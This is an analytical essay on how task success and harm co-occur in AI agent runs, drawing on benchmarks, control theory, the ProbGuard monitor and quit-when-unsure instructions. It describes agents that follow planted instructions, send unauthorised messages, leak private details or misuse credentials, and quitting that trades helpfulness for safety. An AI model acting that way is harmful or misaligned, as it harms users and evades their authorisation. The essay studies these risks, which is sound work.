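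A planted attack gives the agent a harmful task alongside the user's task. An agent that reads everything and follows every instruction may complete both, while one that crashes early completes neither, so success and harm would be positively dependent. In an ordinary request, harm more often comes from a mistake the agent makes in the user's task, so harm tends to accompany failure. This explanation fits both AgentS4D and SABench.

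It also fits *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal assistants. The agents ran errands in a simulated world of businesses and people, and 60 of the tasks contained traps, most of them ordinary situations rather than attacks. In some, the user's wording suggested sending a message but didn't authorise it, such as a request to "see what Dana thinks" of an unapproved draft. In others, the agent could reveal a private detail to a group.

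The published rates imply that three models with basic instructions broke the user's trust less often in runs that met the goal (about 38%, 20% and 23%) than in runs that did not (about 53%, 48% and 43%). These figures are approximate because some of the totals leave out inconclusive runs.

However, AgentS4D is the only one of these benchmarks in which every case contains a planted instruction, and it also measures success and harm differently. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the planted instructions and apply the same checks to both.

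### When the definitions decide the sign

The scoring rules alone can make success and harm positively dependent. In AgentS4D's handbook task, a run counts as complete if it produces any non-empty document in the right place, and as harmful if that document contains confidential data. An agent that never writes a handbook can't put confidential data in it, so most failures will be safe by that measure.

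This may affect many of the cases. In 3,643 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, Zhou and colleagues found evidence of harm in the agent's final response or in the files it delivered. A stricter method, which ignored labels assigned when the case was written, gave a count of 1,499, still about a third of the unsafe runs.

SABench's scoring instead links harm to failure, because one mistake can count as both. A reply to the wrong email, for example, fails to meet the goal and is also an unauthorised write. If harm meant only writes visible to someone outside the workspace, the overall harm rate would fall from 15.2% to 7.6%. The published results don't give the four combinations of success and harm under that definition, so its effect on the link between them is unknown.

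The answer can also depend on when a study checks for harm. In BeSafe-Bench's household tasks, Qwen3-VL Instruct met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of the task but 9% of those that applied during it. A study that checked only the final state would miss many of the violations during the task, which could be more common in either successful or failed runs.

### Runs that stop before the hazard

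An agent can fail before it reaches the danger that the test was designed to measure, and such a run is safe only because the agent had no opportunity to cause harm. If half of an agent's failed runs stop early in this way, and the other half cause harm 60% of the time, the harm rate across all failed runs is 30%. If the agent also causes harm in 50% of its successful runs, it will appear more dangerous when it succeeds, even though the failed runs that reach the danger cause harm more often than the successful ones.

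This problem could reverse the result of AgentS4D. In 543 of the safe runs, Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that the agent had encountered the planted instruction and no deliberate defence against it. The published counts don't separate these runs into successes and failures. If at least 140 of them were among the 177 safe failures, excluding all 543 would make harm at least as common among failures as among successes. That is a large share of the safe failures, but it is plausible if many failed runs broke down early.

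Li and colleagues suspect the same problem in their phone tasks, of which agents completed at most about a quarter. They think safety rates were inflated because the agents rarely got far enough to trigger the risk. This could explain why GPT-4-1106-Preview's failed runs look unusually safe.

Early stopping is less of a concern in SABench because the agent receives the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system at the start. The agent can still fail safely by asking an unnecessary question, which the models did in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs on unambiguous tasks.

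Excluding runs that never met the hazard leaves out runs in which an agent avoided it through good judgement. A user who wants to know how often failed runs cause harm needs to count all failed runs, whether or not they met the hazard. Without the excluded runs, the rate shows only how an agent behaves once it has met the hazard.

### Pooling over agents and tasks

Combining results from different agents or tasks can reverse the sign of the dependence. GPT-5's results in BeSafe-Bench are an example. In both the phone tasks and the household tasks, its failures were more often harmful than its successes. Giving the two settings equal weight produces the opposite result:

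| GPT-5's tasks | P(S) | P(H given S) | P(H given not S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| Household chores | 66% | 62% | 84% |
| Both, with equal weight | 45% | 53% | 49% |

The sign changes because the household tasks were both easier for GPT-5 and more dangerous, so they supply most of the successes in the pooled data and raise the harm rate among them. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Rahman and colleagues report a similar effect. In both software engineering and terminal work, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. In the pooled data, noticing a mistake seemed to go with worse recovery, because agents noticed mistakes more often in terminal work, where they seldom recovered whether or not they noticed.

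In SABench, each of the 11 models had a higher harm rate among its failed runs than among its successful ones, so pooling the models does not explain the overall result. The difference was tiny for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had only two harmful failures each.

In AgentS4D, differences between agents also explain little of the covariance between success and harm. The covariance over all runs is the average covariance within the 20 combinations of model and harness, plus the covariance between the combinations' success and harm rates. If inconclusive runs count as not unsafe, the total is 0.0248, and differences between combinations account for 0.0016 of it, or about 6%.

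Differences between tasks remain a possible explanation in both benchmarks. Each model or combination attempted each task only once, so the results cannot show how success and harm vary together across repeated runs of one agent on the same task.

### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in identifying harm can weaken a real dependence or create a false one. Suppose a grader detects a share a of harmful runs and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is h, the measured rate is

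m = a × h + b × (1 − h) = b + (a − b) × h.

If a and b are the same for successes and failures, the measured difference between the two groups is the true difference multiplied by a − b. The measured difference then has the correct sign as long as the grader is more likely to flag harmful runs than harmless ones, but it is smaller than the true difference.

The measured dependence between success and harm can have the wrong sign if the grader makes more mistakes on successful runs than on failed ones, or the reverse. For example, a successful run may contain more actions, each of which gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose the true harm rate is 10% in both groups and the grader detects every harmful run. If it also flags 20% of harmless successes and 5% of harmless failures, the measured harm rates are 28% and 14.5%. Success and harm then appear positively dependent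 even though they are independent.

False alarms of this size occur in practice. Olieslagers and colleagues read every violation their graders flagged and separated the clear harms from disputable cases, grading errors and faults in the test. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the assistants in the comparison.

| System | Trap runs | Flagged as violations | Clear harms after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
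| GLM 5.3 Flash | 175 | 72 (41%) | 34 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 174 | 43 (25%) | 15 (9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 | 48 (28%) | 27 (16%) |
| Fo without guardrails | 173 | 20 (12%) | 5 (3%) |
| Fo | 172 | 10 (6%) | 0 |

Reading the runs changed both the overall level of harm and the comparison between systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had only slightly more flagged violations than Claude Opus 5.5 but almost twice as many clear harms. The graders missed at most two violations for any of the five systems. Some of the removed cases involved disagreement about what counts as harm, and independent readers might have sorted them differently.

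The corrections are also large enough to change the sign of the dependence. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the published rates imply that about 50 of the 72 flagged runs met the goal and about 22 did not. Reading the flagged runs led to 38 being removed. If all 38 had met the goal, the negative dependence would become much stronger. If the 38 included all 22 failures, only successful runs would have caused clear harm. The published counts of clear harms don't separate successful runs from failed ones, so either is possible.

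SABench uses a fixed list of authorised changes instead of a grader whose verdicts can vary from run to run, but people may disagree with the list. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's verdict. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. The benchmark prohibited the other six, which the annotators would have allowed. The remaining 28 writes had no clear majority, which suggests that many cases near the boundary between authorised and prohibited have no agreed answer.

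### What would show cause and effect?

Running one agent on the same task many times would remove differences between tasks and agents from the comparison, but it can require a lot of computing because failures are often rare. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, 100 runs produce about ten failures. If the true harm rate among failures is 20%, an estimate from ten failures has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,800 runs.

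A study of many tasks needs fewer runs of each if it only has to estimate the average dependence between success and harm within a task. For each task, the researcher calculates the covariance of success and harm across its runs, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and then averages these covariances over tasks. Two runs per task are enough in principle. Olieslagers and colleagues ran each task three times with each system, so their data would allow a rough estimate.

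Even if successful runs of a task cause harm more often than failed runs of the same task, this does not show that harmful actions help the agent succeed. In the credentials example, success and harm were linked only because both depended on the same earlier action.

An experiment can avoid this problem by starting every run from the same state. The researcher pauses a run just before the risky action, such as loading powerful credentials, and copies the state many times. Half of the copies take the action, and the other half take a safer one. All the copies then run to the end, and the researcher compares the four outcomes in the two groups. The group taking the safer action should not receive a refusal message, because the message alone could change the agent's later behaviour.

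The closest existing experiments change the agent's general policy, which affects many kinds of action at once, so they don't isolate the effect of one risky step on the rest of the run. The confirmation trial in SABench reduced both harm and success. In the consumer study, Fo's guardrails reduced flagged violations from 12% to 6% of trap runs, while completion barely changed (70% without them and 71% with them). One likely reason for the difference is that the consumer study had a simulated user who answered the agent's questions, so a pause did not end the run.

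## How is the joint probability for a whole run calculated?

The joint risk of a run can be calculated by working backwards, one step at a time, from the ways the run can end. This gives the probabilities of success, of harm, and of success without harm, which together determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. The calculation needs the probability of every move from one state to another. For language-model agents these probabilities are unknown, so researchers either estimate them from recorded runs or run the agent many times and count the outcomes.

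### What the state must record

In the credentials example, the state must include whether the agent has the credentials and how many steps remain. If the state leaves out the credentials, a run with a hazard of 4% per step looks the same as one with a hazard of 0.2% per step.

The state must also record whether harm has already occurred. A working web service at the end of a run doesn't show whether the agent deleted customer data along the way. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve this by adding a yes/no marker to the state. The marker starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 if the system ever leaves a set of safe states. The state then doesn't need to include the run's full history to show whether the run was safe.

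For tasks with a target, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a three-valued marker to record whether the system has stayed safe and whether it has reached the target. The four-outcome table needs two markers, one for success and one for harm, because a run can both succeed and cause harm.

### Working backwards

Let v_k(x) be the probability of some outcome when the run is in state x with k steps left, and let p(x → y) be the probability that the agent's next step moves the run from x to y. Then

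v_k(x) = Σ p(x → y) × v_(k−1)(y),

where the sum covers every possible next state y. The same equation gives three different probabilities, depending on the values at the end of the run:

- For success, s, the end value is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
- For harm, h, it is 1 if the marker shows that harm has occurred.
- For safe success, g, it is 1 if the task is complete and no harm has occurred.

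The four outcomes follow by subtraction:

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Success | s − g | g |
| Failure | h − s + g | 1 − h − g |

In the credentials example, an agent that has the credentials and has caused no harm so far has a 4% chance of causing harm at the next step. The recursions for that state are

h_k = 0.04 + 0.96 × h_(k−1), starting from h_0 = 0

g_k = 0.96 × g_(k−1), starting from g_0 = 0.9.

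The example doesn't model the repair step by step, so the end value for success is 0.9 with the credentials and 0.5 without them. Replacing 0.04 with 0.002 and 0.9 with 0.5 gives the values without the credentials.

| Steps left | Harm, with credentials | Safe success, with credentials | Harm, without | Safe success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 49.9% |
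| 2 | 7.8% | 82.9% | 0.4% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 73.4% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 59.8% | 2.0% | 49.0% |

The agent loads the credentials in 40% of runs, so at the start

g = 0.4 × 0.598 + 0.6 × 0.490 = 0.533.

The same weighting gives the overall rates found earlier, s = 0.660 and h = 0.146. Unsafe success is then 0.660 − 0.533 = 0.127, safe failure is 0.321 and unsafe failure is 0.019, all as in the original table. The recursion also works when harm affects the rest of the run. For example, if any harm stops the repair, the end value for success is 0 in every state where the marker shows harm, so s equals g.

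### The reach-avoid problem

The calculation so far takes the agent's behaviour as given. Control theorists also ask which policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, makes safe success most likely. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, define the stochastic reach-avoid problem as maximising the probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps while staying in a safe set until then. This maximum is V_k(x), where

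- V_k(x) = 1 if x is in the target,
- V_k(x) = 0 if x is outside the safe set,
- V_k(x) = the largest value, over the available actions, of Σ p(x → y) × V_(k−1)(y) in any other state.

The calculation uses dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step first, then uses that answer to find the best action for the step before, and so on back to the start. With no steps left, V_0(x) is 1 if x is in the target and 0 otherwise.

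The reach-avoid probability can differ from the probability of safe success because it doesn't account for anything that happens after the agent reaches the target. If an agent repairs the service at step 6 and deletes customer data at step 8, it has reached the target safely, but the run is an unsafe success. The two probabilities are equal if the run stops as soon as the task is complete.

Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) reports that methods that divide the state space into a grid have mostly been limited to four or five dimensions. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates lower bounds on the probability. One such bound multiplies the value by a discount factor slightly below 1 at each step.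 With a factor of 0.99, a run that is certain to reach the target safely at step 50 has a bound of 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The bound can therefore be low because a task is long, even if it isn't dangerous.

### Why maximising safe success does not limit harm

A policy that maximises safe success can still cause a lot of harm. In the credentials example, it always loads the credentials, because that raises safe success from 49.0% to 59.8%.

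| | Safe success | Safe failure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always load the credentials | 59.8% | 6.6% | 33.5% |
| Never load them | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |

The reach-avoid objective assigns zero both to a safe failure and to a run that causes harm. Loading the credentials reduces the rate of safe failure by 42.4 percentage points, but safe success rises by only 10.8 points, while harm rises by 31.5.

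The usual remedy is to set a separate limit on harm. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) consider only policies that keep the probability of ever entering a forbidden state below a chosen limit. Among those policies, they maximise the probability of reaching the target before any forbidden state.

Suppose the limit on harm is 10%. Always loading the credentials exceeds the limit, while never loading them leaves most of it unused. The best policy is to load them in a randomly chosen 25% of runs, which gives a 10% chance of harm and a 51.8% chance of safe success. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues similarly prove that the best policy for minimising a cost under a limit on harm may have to be a random choice between two fixed policies, made at the start of the run.

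Such a policy meets the limit only on average. Runs that load the credentials still have a 33.5% chance of harm, so the policy would be unacceptable to someone who needs the risk in every run to stay below 10%.

Minimising a cost under a limit on harm can also favour policies that cause avoidable harm. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first has no cost but always ends in harm, while the second has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the policy must be safe in at least 25% of runs, it minimises the average cost by taking the harmful action half the time. Counting the cost only in safe runs removes this incentive, and always taking the second action, which is safe in 50% of runs, becomes equally good. In a simulation of a delivery robot, this change reduced the average cost of successful deliveries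 from 21.8 to 19.7.

A yes/no harm marker can't change again once harm has occurred, so further harm doesn't count against the policy. If repeated harm matters, the state needs a running total of the damage.

### Why the best policy may need a memory

A limit on the risk of harm can mean that the best policy needs memory. In a given state, a stationary policy gives each action a fixed probability, regardless of the time or the history. Omidi and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the best stationary policy can have a success probability almost 100 percentage points lower than the best policy overall.

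The paper's example has three states: undecided, success and harm. In the undecided state, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or make an attempt. Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success, a 2% chance of harm and a 90% chance of leaving the agent undecided. The chance of harm over the whole run must not exceed 16%.

With unlimited time, any stationary policy that ever makes attempts, even very rarely, eventually ends in success (80% of runs) or harm (20%). That harm rate exceeds the limit, so the only permitted stationary policy is to wait forever, which never succeeds. A policy with memory can instead choose once, at the start, either to keep trying (with probability 0.8) or to wait forever (with probability 0.2). It then succeeds in 64% of runs and causes harm in 16%.

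The gap between the policy with memory and the stationary policy grows as attempts become safer. If only 1% of decided runs end in harm and the limit is 0.99%, the policy with memory succeeds in 98% of runs, while the only stationary policy that meets the limit still never succeeds.

Remembering the number of attempts works almost as well as the random choice. An agent that stops after 15 attempts succeeds in 63.5% of runs and causes harm in 15.9%. The result also assumes that the run has no time limit. If the run must end after 100 steps, a stationary policy that makes an attempt with probability 0.16 at each step meets the 16% limit on harm and succeeds in 64% of runs. The disadvantage of a stationary policy may therefore be much smaller for agents with a fixed maximum number of steps.

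It was smaller in a simulation of a ship trying to reach a port in random winds. The ship could anchor in shallow water, which was safe but meant never arriving. Across 12 limits on harm, the policy with memory raised the chance of arriving by at most 16% over a stationary policy constructed from the same solution. In that case, the increase was from 13.8% to 16.0%. The limit itself mattered far more:

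| Required probability of no harm | Reaches the port | Stays at anchor | Hits the island or leaves the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

### ProbGuard: learning the probabilities from recorded runs

The true transition probabilities of a language-model agent are unknown, but researchers can estimate them by recording runs and counting the moves between states. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses this method to predict harm by learning a Markov chain, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to every other.

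In ProbGuard, an expert first chooses a few yes/no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move between states. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of 16.85%.

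While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe one. It uses the harm recursion above, usually without a limit on the number of steps. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions.

Wang and Wei tested the method on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They used 30 recorded runs to learn the chain for each task.

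| Response to a predicted risk | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most completed ones. Many tasks probably started below the 0.9 threshold, because the agent's initial chance of staying safe averaged only about 59%. Warning the agent instead preserved far more completed runs but left more than five times as many unsafe ones. The table gives only separate totals for harm and completion, so it doesn't show how often they occurred together.

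The other test used seven scenarios in a driving simulator, where the driving software didn't contain a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In three scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation, which may be too late to help. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds' warning but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

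Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that estimating probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving tests and 530 to 100,000 in the household tasks, where the guarantee covers more properties. Even that accuracy would be of little use for checking whether an agent meets a 1% limit on harm.

### Adding success to the chain

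ProbGuard's chain and the transition matrix that Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated for SafetyDrift both predict harm but not task success. To calculate the joint risk, we need a chain with a separate end state for each of the four outcomes (success or failure, with or without harm).

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) comes close with a method called TraceToChain, which learns a chain with two end states, success and failure. The same mathematics works with four. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and let R contain the probabilities of moving from each unfinished state to each end state. The probabilities of the final outcomes are then

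B = (I − Q)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the average numbers of visits to each unfinished state.

Suppose there is only one unfinished state. At each step, the run has an 85% chance of continuing, an 8% chance of ending in safe success, 1% in unsafe success, 5% in safe failure and 1% in unsafe failure. The run visits the unfinished state an average of 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.67, times. Multiplying each chance of ending by 6.67 gives the probabilities for the whole run, which are 53.3% for safe success, 6.7% for unsafe success, 33.3% for safe failure and 6.7% for unsafe failure. If harm can occur before the end, each unfinished state must be split in two, one for runs that have already caused harm and one for those that haven't.

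TraceToChain also tests whether a chain fits the data. In 15 sets of artificial runs, the next state depended on the previous two states, which breaks the Markov assumption. A test based on when runs succeeded missed this in all 15 sets, while a test comparing one-step and two-step memory detected it in all of them. On other artificial runs not used for fitting, the predicted success curve was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Because the runs were artificial, these results are little evidence that such a chain would fit a real agent.

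Some evidence from real agents suggests that chains of this kind can predict success. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovers states and the moves between them from 12 public datasets, in which agents used between 6 and 42 kinds of action. The resulting models helped predict task failure and could flag failing runs of the coding agent SWE-agent before they finished.

### Counting outcomes over repeated runs

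A simpler method is to run the agent many times on the same task and count how often each of the four outcomes occurs. This doesn't require choosing states or making a Markov assumption. If an outcome has probability p, its estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In the credentials example, where an unsafe success has a probability of 12.7%, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points after 100 runs and 1.1 after 1,000.

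If no run causes harm, the estimated risk is zero, but the true risk may be higher. If p is the risk of harm per run, the chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 runs without harm, for example, the risk could still be 1%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless runs.

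The same bound applies to any outcome in the table that never occurs. For a conditional probability, n is the number of runs that meet the condition. If 60 of 100 runs succeed and none of those 60 causes harm, P(S and H) could be as high as 3%, and P(H given S) as high as 5%.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a faulty server setting makes an agent cause harm in half of its runs on one day in ten, and the agent never causes harm on other days. The overall risk is 5% per run, but a tester who runs the agent 300 times on a single day has a 90% chance of seeing no harm and wrongly concluding that the risk is below 1%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that shared hidden conditions also make an unbroken series of successes more likely than it would be if the runs were independent.

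### Rare outcomes

A learned chain doesn't necessarily estimate the probability of rare harm better than counting harmful runs does. Multiplying the chain's estimated probabilities gives the same answer as counting if harm always follows the same sequence of states and the recorded runs reach those states in no other way.

When no harm has been recorded, the estimated risk can depend almost entirely on whether imaginary observations are added to the data. ProbGuard and TraceToChain normally add one for each possible move, so that an unseen move doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose a state has five possible next states, one of which is harmful, and none of the 50 recorded moves from it led to harm. The estimated hazard is then 1/55, or 1.8%, which compounds to 16.8% over ten steps. Without the imaginary observations, both figures would be zero.

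Starting extra runs from dangerous states can give much better estimates of the risk of harm. Suppose harm requires the agent to pass through three stages, each with a 10% chance of being completed, so the overall risk is 0.1%. In 3,000 complete runs, a tester would expect only three cases of harm, and the standard error would be 58% of the risk. Starting 1,000 runs at each of the three stages instead reduces the standard error to about 16% of the risk. However, the starting states must be typical of how the agent reaches each stage. A saved state from one unusual run could give a precise but wrong estimate.

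### Poorly chosen states

A chain can be accurate on average but wrong about particular runs. Suppose the state in the credentials example records only whether harm has occurred. A chain fitted to many ten-step runs would estimate a hazard of about 1.57% per step and a total risk of 14.6%, which is the correct average. But it would forecast 14.6% both for runs with the credentials, where the risk is 33.5%, and for runs without them, where the risk is 2.0%.

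The chain would also be wrong about longer runs, predicting a 54.7% risk over fifty steps when the true figure is 40.5%. The test for two-step memory wouldn't reveal the problem, because all runs that are still free of harm have the same recorded history. Wang and Wei acknowledge that leaving out relevant history can bias ProbGuard's estimates, and that their formal guarantees don't cover this kind of error.

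Adding more facts to the state can solve this problem but requires more data. Five yes/no facts give up to 32 states, and ten give up to 1,024. With only 30 recorded runs, most of those states would appear rarely or never.

### Agents that change

Estimates from recorded runs apply to the agent that produced them, and a new model, different instructions or a new tool can change the probabilities. If a new version of the agent loads the credentials in 60% of runs instead of 40%, the risk of harm rises from 14.6% to 20.9%, even if every later hazard stays the same.

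An advantage of a chain over counting is that a researcher who knows which probabilities have changed can replace those and keep the rest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an approximate formula for the effect of a small change on eventual success. The formula combines how often runs visit the affected state with the chance of success from the states that follow. The method is meant to help decide which changes warrant new tests. It can't detect changes that nobody has measured, and a new model may well behave differently in every state.

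The monitor can also change the agent's behavior. ProbGuard learns its chain before the agent goes into use and doesn't update it during the run. If ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's instructions, the agent may become more careful, but the next forecast is still based on runs without warnings. To estimate the joint risk of the agent and the monitor together, researchers need to record runs with the monitor switched on.

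## When does the link between success and harm change a decision?

The link between success and harm changes a decision if harm is more serious, or less serious, in a successful run than in a failed one. It also matters when people keep only some runs, when the agent can stop partway, or when developers train the agent on its successes. In other cases, the separate probabilities of success and harm, P(S) and P(H), are enough to make the decision.

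### When the two rates are enough

Suppose success is worth V to the user and harm costs L, whether or not they occur together. A safe success is then worth V, an unsafe success V − L, a safe failure nothing and an unsafe failure −L. Weighting each value by its probability gives the expected value of a run:

V × P(S) − L × P(H).

P(S and H) doesn't appear in the expected value, so the three agents compared at the start, which all succeed in 80% of runs and cause harm in 20%, are all worth 0.8V − 0.2L.

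Decision theorists call this condition additive independence. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) says it holds when preferences depend only on the separate probabilities of each attribute, not on their joint distribution. The condition describes what a person values, so data about an AI agent can't show whether it holds. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives a counterexample, a utility function that ranks gambles higher when health and wealth go together. A person's choices can reveal such a preference. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) treats a correlation as irrelevant if changing it, with the separate probabilities held fixed, never affects what a person chooses.

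### When harm costs more in a successful run

Let L be the cost of harm in a failed run, and D the extra cost of harm in a successful one. The expected value becomes

V × P(S) − L × P(H) − D × P(S and H).

If harm cancels the value of success, D equals V. For example, a repaired web service may be worth nothing to a company that has lost its customer data. If people use only successful runs, harm in a failed run may not matter. A coding agent might work in an isolated copy of a project, where a security flaw matters only if the code passes its tests and the company adopts it. The table applies both cases to the three agents. In the last column, L is the loss from harm in a run that people use.

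| When the agent causes harm | Separate values | Harm cancels success | Only successful runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in failed runs | 0.8V − 0.2L | 0.8V − 0.2L | 0.8V |
| Independently of success | 0.8V − 0.2L | 0.64V − 0.2L | 0.8V − 0.16L |
| Only in successful runs | 0.8V − 0.2L | 0.6V − 0.2L | 0.8V − 0.2L |

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores agents in the second way, giving no credit for a success that fails any of six conditions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed at least one condition. For a Mistral model, the share was 76% in retail tasks and 78% in airline tasks. Two of the conditions concern the quality of the interaction, so not all of these failures are harmful.

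The link also matters when there is a limit on harm among accepted results. In the credentials example, 14.6% of all runs cause harm, but 19.2% of successful runs do. If a company accepts only successful runs and allows harm in at most 15% of them, the agent fails to qualify, even though its overall rate of harm is below 15%.

### Should the agent load the credentials?

With separate values for success and harm, loading the credentials raises the expected value of a run by

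0.40 × V − 0.315 × L.

The agent should load them if and only if the loss from harm, L, is less than about 1.27 times the value of success, V (0.40/0.315 ≈ 1.27).

An overseer who looks only one step ahead sees that loading the credentials raises the hazard of the next step from 0.002 to 0.04, a difference of 0.038. If the overseer compares this with the full 0.40 gain in success, the break-even ratio is 0.40/0.038, or about 10.5. The overseer therefore wrongly approves loading the credentials whenever L/V is between 1.27 and 10.5. At L = 5V, loading them seems to add 0.21V to the value of a run but actually reduces it by 1.18V.

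The error grows with the number of steps the agent takes after loading the credentials. The table assumes that the gain in success stays at 0.40.

| Steps after loading | Extra probability of harm | Break-even L/V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 17.5% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 31.5% | 1.27 |
| 20 | 51.9% | 0.77 |

None of these ratios depends on how often success and harm occur in the same run. If harm cancels success, the overlap does matter. Loading the credentials then raises the probability of a valuable success by only 0.108, and the break-even ratio falls to 0.108/0.315, or 0.34. With the same success and harm rates but a different overlap, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.59. (Setting L to zero here gives the maximisation of safe success.)

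### Stopping partway

An agent that can stop should continue only if, given what it has learned, continuing is worth more than stopping. Suppose stopping has a value of zero, no harm has occurred yet, and the loss from harm, L, is twice the value of success, V. Halfway through a run, the agent learns which of two equally likely situations it is in. Averaged across the two situations, the probability of success is 0.7 and the probability of harm is 0.2, so a run without the option to stop is worth 0.7V − 0.2L = 0.3V.

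If harm is more likely in the situation where success is more likely, the probabilities of success and harm might be 0.9 and 0.3 in one situation and 0.5 and 0.1 in the other. Continuing is worth 0.3V in both, so the option to stop adds nothing. If harm is less likely where success is more likely, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1 in one situation and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. Continuing is then worth 0.7V in the first and −0.1V in the second, so an agent that stops in the second raises the average value of a run from 0.3V to 0.35V.

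Stopping is therefore most useful when the same warning sign predicts both failure and harm. The agent must see the sign early enough to act on it. A link between success and harm that appears only at the end of the run can't help the agent decide when to stop.

### Agents told to quit when unsure

Bonagiri and colleagues tested how well agents use the option to stop. They ran 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools and makes the situations deliberately difficult. The users' requests were mostly harmless but left out important information. Each model worked under three sets of instructions:

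- The baseline didn't mention quitting.
- The "simple quit" instructions told the agent that it could stop at any time.
- The "specified quit" instructions required it to stop if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It was to continue if it could gather that information safely.

In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In the paper's illustration, the baseline agent sends the money to the first one, and the agent with the simple instructions notices the ambiguity but does the same. The agent with the specified instructions stops and asks which address to use.

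Across all 12 models, the specified instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple instructions raised safety by only 0.17, with almost no effect on helpfulness. The table compares the baseline with the specified instructions for six of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
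| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the effect of quitting because it includes models that hardly ever quit. In the five models that quit more than a quarter of the tasks, safety rose by an average of 0.73 and helpfulness fell by 0.15. If the value of each score doesn't depend on the other, quitting is worthwhile for these models unless a point of helpfulness is worth more than about five times as much as a point of safety.

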